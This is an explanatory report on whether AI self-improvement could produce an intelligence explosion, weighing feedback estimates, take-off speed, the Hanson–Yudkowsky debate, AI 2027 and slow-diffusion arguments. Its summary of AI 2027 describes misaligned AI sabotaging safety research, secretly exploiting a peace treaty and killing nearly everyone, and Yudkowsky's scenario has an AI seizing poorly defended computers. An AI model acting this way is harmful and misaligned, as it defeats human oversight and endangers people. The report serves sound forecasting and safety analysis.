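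In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a more ambitious claim. As he states it, the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, they will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators, and human history will undergo a fundamental discontinuity. These claims need separate support. Even if r is above 1, software that is a thousand times as efficient lets a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers. It doesn't follow that any of them is a thousand times as intelligent, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

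Defenders can reply that they need less than this. Chalmers requires only enough steps to reach superintelligence within decades, and the steps need to work in only one type of system. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that tend to rise with it. This is a fair defence of Chalmers, but it doesn't support the stronger claims of Good, who was certain, or Vinge, who thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye".

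### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers train small models to see which ideas work, and this takes a great many chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models used only 10 per cent. The worked cases left experiments out. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

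Economists describe this with the CES formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes. Let N be the quantity of AI research labour and E the computing power for experiments. If the two are poor substitutes, with the exponent at −1, research effort is

R = 1 / (1/N + 1/E)

Suppose N and E both start at 1, so R is 0.5. Raising N to 10 while E stays at 1 raises R to 0.91. Raising N to 1,000 raises R only to 0.999, just under twice its starting value. Once effort stops rising, b slows growth, however large r seemed. If the two inputs are good substitutes, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments and the explosion continues.

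*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines whether researchers and chips can easily replace each other in AI research. If they can, companies will buy many more chips when researchers become expensive compared with chips. Whitfill and Wu looked for this pattern in how AI companies had responded to changing prices. They later joined Cunningham's group, which calls the findings inconclusive. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but it would be very expensive. Companies could also ask their research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

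There are two good replies to the bottleneck argument. A better researcher needs fewer experiments, because she can tell in advance which ones are worth running. And as algorithms improve, some experiments need less computation. But Epoch AI warns that this second effect may be small, because testing an idea may take the same amount of computation however efficient the software is. Hardware and software have also improved at similar rates, possibly because new algorithms are only worth discovering once there are bigger computers to run them.

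Cunningham and colleagues discuss stronger evidence for this last possibility. A 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others found that improvements in AI algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. An extreme version of this would be

ability = min(S, T) × T

where T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising S from 50 to 100 doubles the result, but raising it from 100 to 200 achieves nothing. AI researchers could go on discovering brilliant algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

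However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept buying larger computers. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, because computing power has been growing the whole time. The bottleneck is the best reason to doubt an explosion driven by software alone, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that progress could speed up.

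### How much AI already helps

The argument assumes that AI can do AI research. In 2010 that was a guess about the distant future, and Chalmers wrote that year that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. There is now direct evidence, but most of it comes from companies that sell AI.

In Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, and that this is speeding up its work. They add that no system can yet design and develop its successor without people, and that such a system is "not inevitable". They report that by the second quarter of 2026 each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't measure whether the code was worth adding.

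Favaro and Clark also compared the research decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the humans half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This result, also self-reported, is more interesting than the lines of code, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that sceptics expect people to keep longest.

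The other figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect vary widely. Anthropic staff who answered a survey for the Mythos Preview system card (the report a company publishes about a new model) estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported. When Joel Becker and his colleagues at METR measured the work of experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, they found that AI had made the programmers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a reason to distrust surveys.

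OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company wouldn't devote so much of a scarce resource to something useless. But the figure only measures the computing power the assistants used, and it isn't clear how much research OpenAI got from them.

The companies' tests of their models also give mixed results. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where a program can check each attempt, but they still fail most of the time at complex debugging. Outside the companies, Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers rated research ideas from AI highly compared with ideas from people. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt research on its own and reported in 2026 that it was weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

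This evidence clearly shows that AI can do some AI research, and more of it than a year ago. Some people would already call this recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes that others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR's economists avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

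The simple model assumed that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two quantities that someone could measure:

strength of the feedback = r × e × k

Here e is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and k is how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. If the product ek is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

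To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Judging from past models, k is about 6.5, so each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, a doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort, so each extra point has to raise effort by roughly 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

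Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as the Anthropic survey suggests, each point has been worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent

The group concludes that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, even on a figure that it considers very likely too high.

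The 9 per cent corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.56, but other assumptions that are no less reasonable give very different values. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the feedback is already past the threshold. On the other hand, making engineers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs chips. In one estimate, staff salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour is a third of research effort, the same survey answer implies that research effort is multiplied by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

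| Assumption | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Software improves threefold a year, and research effort has quadrupled | 0.56 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Labour is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Both changes | 0.39 |

With both changes, the answer is below 1 again. So it seems more likely than not that the threshold hasn't been reached, but this conclusion is too uncertain to rely on heavily. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

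It is also an average over more than a year of fast progress, and the recent part matters most. Suppose AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

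Feedback below the threshold still speeds things up. If its strength is 0.56, every improvement leads to a further 0.56 as much, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on. Adding these up,

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

As long as companies keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate, progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. At a strength of 0.39, the figure is 1.6. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled the pace of its research, and there might still be no explosion. If it stopped adding staff and chips, progress would gradually slow.

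Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. AI is best at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making a program run faster, and some of these leave little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Further progress on that step then saves almost nothing until somebody improves the other one. The result would be a short period of rapid progress followed by a slowdown.

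The same weakness could limit what an explosion changes, because an ability that improves itself may not improve the other abilities people care about. Chalmers listed this among his obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in a narrow set of abilities, including programming, games and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Machines might then solve famous problems in mathematics within months while medicine and management changed at about their usual speed. They add that the acceleration might not stay narrow, because a narrow system trying to improve its test scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful for nearly everything.

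## How fast an AI take-off would be, and who would lead it

If AI systems start to improve themselves, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which writers on AI call the take-off, could last anywhere from an afternoon to a century. By a "fast" take-off, some writers mean that it will be over quickly, others that ability will jump instead of climbing steadily, and others that one project will get far ahead of the rest. None of these implies the others. A single discovery could cause a jump in ability that takes decades to change anything outside the laboratory, and ten rival companies could keep pace with one another through a very quick take-off.

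### How long the transition lasts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted take-offs by length. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The length matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. In a fast take-off, people could only rely on preparations already in place, while a slow one would give governments time to try out policies and correct their mistakes.

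Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, quoted by AI Impacts, under which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output recently took 19 years to double, so in a slow take-off, a few years of extraordinary growth would serve as a warning before the one-year doubling.

A take-off can pass this test, involve no jump, and still be quick. In an example from the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. To fill in the numbers, we can also assume that AI starts with 1.2 units of output for every 100 that people produce, and that human output grows by 3 per cent a year.

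| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 3.6 | 107 | 5% |
| 2 | 106 | 11 | 117 | 10% |
| 3 | 109 | 32 | 142 | 21% |
| 4 | 113 | 97 | 210 | 48% |
| 5 | 116 | 292 | 408 | 94% |
| 6 | 119 | 875 | 994 | 144% |

The total doubles over the first four years and only later doubles within a single year, so this is a slow take-off by Christiano's test. Yet AI grows from about 1 per cent of the economy to 88 per cent in six years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition and would feel very fast to job seekers. Roodman's curve of past growth gives a similar result, with the first one-year doubling beginning about five and a half years after a four-year doubling ends.

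World output can also fail to reflect a change in AI's abilities. If half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper to produce, a $100 basket of goods falls to $55. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50, because the other half hasn't changed. Machines could therefore become vastly more capable with little further effect on measured output, and Christiano's four-year warning might never come.

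### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a project could gain one depends on how far ahead it is and on how fast everyone is moving. If two projects follow the same path, one some time behind the other,

leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(delay / doubling time)

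Effective compute, one measure of ability, combines the number and quality of a developer's chips with the efficiency of its software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute has recently doubled about every three months. At that pace, a project two months ahead has 1.6 times the effective compute of its rival. If the doubling time fell to a week, the same lead would give it about 400 times as much. If it fell to a day, which Forethought considers conceivable but doesn't predict, the factor would be about 10¹⁸.

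A lead that hardly matters today could become enormous during a fast take-off. The calculation assumes that the follower can't copy the leader's work and that the leader doesn't run into a limit first. It also leaves out what the leader does with its advantage, and the United States, which had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union, did not use them to rule the world.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

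Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI take-off in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, where they both wrote. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster. Yudkowsky expected one AI to "FOOM", improving within weeks or hours until it was "way the hell smarter than anything else around", while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together.

Yudkowsky's main argument, like Good's, was that AI would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to an investor who buys more bonds with the interest instead of spending it. Steady returns give y = m × t, while reinvested returns give

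dy/dt = m × y

which grows exponentially. He thought that self-improvement would be even less likely to stay at a human pace. Either each improvement would lead to too few others and progress would stop, or it would explode. Anything between these would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

This is the weakest step in his case. A reader commented on the post that m can have any value, so slow growth isn't a special case. The estimates in the previous section support this objection, since the different returns for computer vision and chess both led to progress on a human timescale.

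Yudkowsky's other arguments don't depend on that step. An AI that was improving slowly might suddenly get much more hardware, by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. He supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. Changes that would have taken fifty years would then take five, and each would make 10,000 times as much hardware more useful. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it can sustain a chain reaction.

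Yudkowsky also thought that existing computers seemed far less powerful than they were because nobody knew how to make them think. A neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor of the time ran two billion steps a second. The first program to use that speed well could take thought from the neuron's pace to the processor's almost at once. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains in their gross anatomy, yet humans took over the planet. He treated this as a slight hint that a few last changes to a mind can make an enormous difference.

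Hanson answered with a thought experiment that opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their exchange. He imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for millions. It has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

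Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team spent years doing this, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about what the tools would look like and had a long head start. But his team never became dramatically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

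Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far a winner gets ahead of its competitors. The gap is wider if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win helps bring about the next. It is narrower if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or buy from one another. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry spread to many peoples. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added that the gap also depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over, while Douglas Engelbart's computer tools did not let his team do the same.

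Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the crux was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If one insight let an AI find the next before anybody else did, it might soon out-learn the rest of the world. Hanson thought such insights were rare, because studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small advances. He credited most successes in AI to cheaper hardware, which let researchers use old methods on a larger scale. He attributed humanity's advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to accumulate knowledge. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans the way late adopters of farming and industry could copy the pioneers.

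### What has happened since

Yudkowsky was right about two things that mattered a great deal to Hanson's wider view. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements, while Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before ems. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later prediction-by-prediction review of the debate, judges him right on both.

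The review still puts Hanson slightly ahead, largely because of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in large AI projects doubled about every six months, and most of the progress in AI depended on that growth. Developers also settled on one general design, the neural network, and mostly on one kind, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, and rivals can adopt it. Yudkowsky had expected AI designs to differ too much for improvements to spread this way.

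Some readers disputed the review's scoring. They pointed out that developers can't simply transfer what one language model has learned to another, and often train a new model without reusing much of the old one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. It seems fair to say, as one commenter did, that Yudkowsky was right that AI would come soon and that its designs would be very general, while Hanson was right about computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

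In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Yudkowsky said this refuted the idea that accumulated human knowledge would hold AI back, since three days of training had replaced centuries of study. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. The evidence so far favors Hanson on this point, since language models, which are much less narrow, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

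Yudkowsky replied that AI has needed so much computing power because researchers weren't clever enough to manage with less. This could be true, and it would make his scenario more dangerous, since a cleverer AI researcher would find huge numbers of chips ready to use. But his reply explains why his prediction failed without providing a new way to check the theory behind it.

In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson now expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months. He objects that FOOM requires one small venture to stop all others from using its key innovation, and to manage enormous growth without the coordination problems of large organisations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligence could build its own economy and would find coordination easy. As a commenter pointed out, this reply assumes that the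 AI has already pulled ahead. It doesn't explain how the AI got through the early stage, when its owners could still notice and its rivals could still catch up.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the gap between the leading American AI companies at zero to two months. Hanson's side would expect a gap that small, but people were still directing the research at that point, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once they no longer did.

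### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides AI improving AI, which both men talked about as one process, into three feedback loops. In the *software* loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI. In the *chip technology* loop, it designs better chips. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the mines and machines that supply them, to make more chips for training better AI. The percentages in the table are Forethought's rough judgements, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

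| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could keep accelerating alone | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to get new designs into production | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects the software loop to start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect the data they need to automate it by observing their own staff. Chip technology is harder to automate because the knowledge often passes from one specialist to the next inside other companies, and testing an idea takes physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

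Each later loop adds to the earlier ones, so an explosion could still happen if software alone fails to produce one. Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops about 90 per cent. The last figure is high because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, whereas research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. An explosion driven by all three loops might begin at the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s and take years to become fast.

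The software route would concentrate power most, because a company that already owns many chips and the best algorithms could improve its software without anyone else's help. It could go through several doublings before a rival had trained one new model. Since most AI chips and leading developers are in the United States, the winner would probably be there too. Better chips require cooperation from firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The full set of loops also needs mines, power stations and builders, which gives many more countries influence. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states could do well, because they can expand their industry quickly and have permissive rules.

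These routes may not stay separate. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and the slower feedback loops drive progress later. If the leader's methods leaked during the stall, its rivals could catch up and power would spread. If the methods stayed secret, the leader could buy or control much of the industry that the next stage needed, and a wide supply chain would no longer restrain it once suppliers couldn't refuse it.

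### An explosion of robots and factories

The chip production loop is part of what people who study AI call an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories for all kinds of products, not only chips, and the factories build more robots. Hanson's em economy also grows because capital can buy more labour, but in an industrial explosion the labour has to include physical work.

Robots that build more robots could multiply quickly even from a small base. If ten million robots doubled in number every year, there would be about ten billion after ten years. Forethought estimates that energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times today's chip production, or 17 doublings. All the energy of the Sun would allow another 30. Chip production would reach the Earth limit in 17 years if it doubled every year, or in 17 months if it doubled every month.

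Nobody knows how short the doubling time could get. Fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days, so physics allows some complicated machinery to copy itself that fast. Forethought admits that making general-purpose chips might take longer than making fly brains. The first doublings would be slower because people would still have to build many of the mines and factories, and Caplan's objection about permits, land and other bottlenecks applies fully here. An industrial explosion is therefore unlikely to surprise the world within a single month, even if a software explosion could.

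### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to put these pieces in order with dates. The scenario was published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. Kokotajlo and Lifland presented it as an uncertain story that they hoped would "rhyme with reality".

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In early 2026, its AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027, AI has almost fully automated programming, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. The systems then take over AI research, and by the end of the year they are much better than the best people at every mental task. They are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research,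 somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing, its AI designs successors that share the AI's goals. An industrial explosion begins in 2028, and America and China make a peace deal that their AI systems secretly use to serve themselves. In 2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows the project down for a few months, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work.

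Lifland discusses these choices in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The authors thought the racing ending was more likely. They tried to write a hopeful ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within a few months, but they couldn't make the politics believable. They chose what they thought most likely for the main events, but gave the AI's particular goals only a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Lifland also said that a story made only of probable events would be too tame. If something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, even though it has a 67 per cent chance of happening at least once in three years.

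The scenario depends on several assumptions that could each be wrong. In early 2024, when the work began, Kokotajlo thought that AI mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks, and that training could supply it within a few years. The scenario also assumes that feedback is strong enough to take AI from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year, mostly through software. Finally, it assumes that the leader feels close pressure from a rival, which is why the theft matters.

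In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. A score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted. Part of the gap arose because the group's estimate for early 2025, made before METR published its study of experienced programmers, was too high. In a later comment on Second Thoughts, a member of the grading team said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the predictions.

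The overall figure of 65 per cent depends heavily on how the measures are combined. When the AI Futures Project averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the story, would become about 50, which moves the end of the take-off to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated that the take-off would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Lifland's median forecast put fully automated programming later still, in the early 2030s, and superintelligence about two years after that.

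The grading couldn't test the claims that make *AI 2027* alarming, which are about what happens after AI automates research. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about revenue, test scores and chips, and someone who expected no intelligence explosion could have made similar ones. Still, the grading was honest, and few forecasters make it so easy for others to check their predictions.

One of its results bears on who would lead. AI 2027 placed OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the real gap was two months at most. A company with such a small lead is less likely to dominate the others, but it also has less time to stop and fix a dangerous system before a rival overtakes it.

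### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the picture of a single AI that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI research consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, designing systems and testing them, and that developers can automate each with a separate tool. Each better tool would help developers build the next one faster, so progress could accelerate without any system that rewrote its own code or had plans of its own.

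Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. A translation service, however good it becomes, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Other services would design bridges or find drugs, and some would develop new services on request. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, while people decided which jobs to give them. This is close to Hanson's view that the whole system improves together, although Drexler's main concern was safety.

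AI has developed only partly in this way. Companies use AI for many limited tasks, and people still decide what goes into the next version. But a single model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions, which leaves less need for a separate service for each job. Customers have also wanted systems that act on their own. The AI Futures Project judged that *AI 2027* was broadly right to predict coding assistants that work more like employees, making large changes without step-by-step instructions. This weakens Drexler's hope that useful AI would mostly not involve agents, though it doesn't refute him, because he expected people to build some.

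Separate services also would not make a take-off slow or spread its benefits. If one company owned all the best services for AI research, it could use them privately to build better ones, as OpenBrain does with its agents. Its lead over competitors would then grow in the same way, even though none of its systems had the goal of getting ahead.

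## Why AI might change the world slowly

A company could automate all of its AI research and still change very little outside the company for years. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, has to test it, connect it to old records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model speeds up only some of this work.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects on the economy will take decades. They call this their median outcome and don't put a probability on it. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, but over decades, and institutions had a large part in deciding how. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current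 AI, a prediction and a prescription.

### From invention to everyday use

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and society adapts. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention need not speed up the later stages.

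Unreliable AI methods take longer to turn into products. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80 per cent of the time. Reliability falls further on long tasks. An AI system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time.

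Some failures appear only in real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how this limits products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Developers have to wait for the failures that their systems learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Reorganising work takes longest. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line.

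People in the technology industry have often underestimated these delays. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, remembers a man in 2017 pointing at a green field and saying robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. Mounk also asks whether something on the scale of electricity can be called normal, even if it takes decades. The word seems badly chosen, and Narayanan regularly has to explain that he isn't an AI sceptic.

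The comparison with electricity is weaker than the general point about delay, because AI can help people adopt it by writing software, training staff and planning new workflows, which an electric motor could not do. It also arrives over the internet on devices that people already own. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but points out that this doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies, and an S-curve and an explosion do look much alike in their early years.

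New firms can also avoid the delay. An old insurer may need twenty years to rebuild itself around AI, but a start-up with no old systems could take its customers sooner. This would work best in lightly regulated markets and worst in medicine, where a new hospital faces the same rules as an old one.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

*AI as Normal Technology* rejected fast take-offs and treated the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, adds that self-improvement alone would not change this conclusion, because the limits on AI's impact lie mostly outside AI systems and an AI would not remove them by rewriting its own code.

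The position in 2026 is more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure both progress towards recursive self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's use. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

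This revision is sensible, but it means the framework can no longer count as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because its forecast now holds only if there isn't one. The framework's remaining claim is that an explosion inside AI companies would reach the rest of the economy slowly. This claim doesn't depend on whether Good was right about machines.

Some evidence also suggests that the discontinuity hasn't arrived. Kapoor and colleagues describe a test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The test is a useful check on companies' claims about their own systems, but it covered only two cases, so it is a poor guide to what the next models will do.

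Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now give more attention to whether people can remove the obstacles. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If so, how quickly AI changes medicine is partly a political choice.

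### If half of all work became instant

Slow adoption only delays change. If AI took forty years to spread through the economy instead of four, the world of the year 3000 might look much the same either way. Economists make a separate argument that growth would stay limited for as long as some necessary work still needed people.

They call such work a weak link. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. One bad seal can destroy a shuttle, however good its engines are. Charles Jones, whose model of a shrinking population is discussed earlier in this report, developed the idea further in 2011.

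Suppose a report takes 100 hours of work, 50 for drafting and 50 for checking, and a machine makes the drafting instant. Each report now takes 50 hours, so the same staff can produce twice as many. Making the machine a million times better adds nothing, because all the remaining time goes on checking. If people still do a fraction h of the work, and the rest takes no time,

output / original output = 1 / h

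If half of all work, measured by time, becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before (h = 0.5), output only doubles. Even that requires the people who used to draft reports to switch to checking them. If they can't, the existing checkers get through only as many reports as before, and output doesn't rise.

The formula also assumes fixed proportions, with every report needing the same amount of checking. Usually, people can make up for a scarce input by using more of a cheap one, as a hospital short of nurses can buy more monitors. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as substitution gets easier. If the automated tasks become unlimited and workers can move freely between the remaining ones, the CES formula from earlier sections gives

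output / original output = (1 / h)^(1 / (1 − σ))

for any σ below 1.

| Share of work automated | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If σ is 1 or higher, automating even half of the work would remove the limit. The weak-link argument therefore holds only if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and how much weak links limit growth depends on σ, which nobody knows well for future technology.

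Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put the argument into a model of AI in 2017. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, AI could replace people in producing ideas and in principle make growth explode, but the sectors that are hard to improve hold growth down. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago. When one sector gets much more productive, as farming did, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of spending. The sectors that improve slowly then make up more of the economy and increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

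Jones has since applied the same reasoning to research, where one slow step can hold up discovery, much as a shortage of chips for experiments might hold up AI companies. In a 2026 model, he and Christopher Tonetti let AI automate the production of both goods and ideas and still found that weak links slow growth.

### The case for growth of 30 per cent a year

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world product growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, it would double every 2.6 years. He argued that such growth was plausible this century because AI workers could restore the feedback loop that broke when richer societies stopped having more children.

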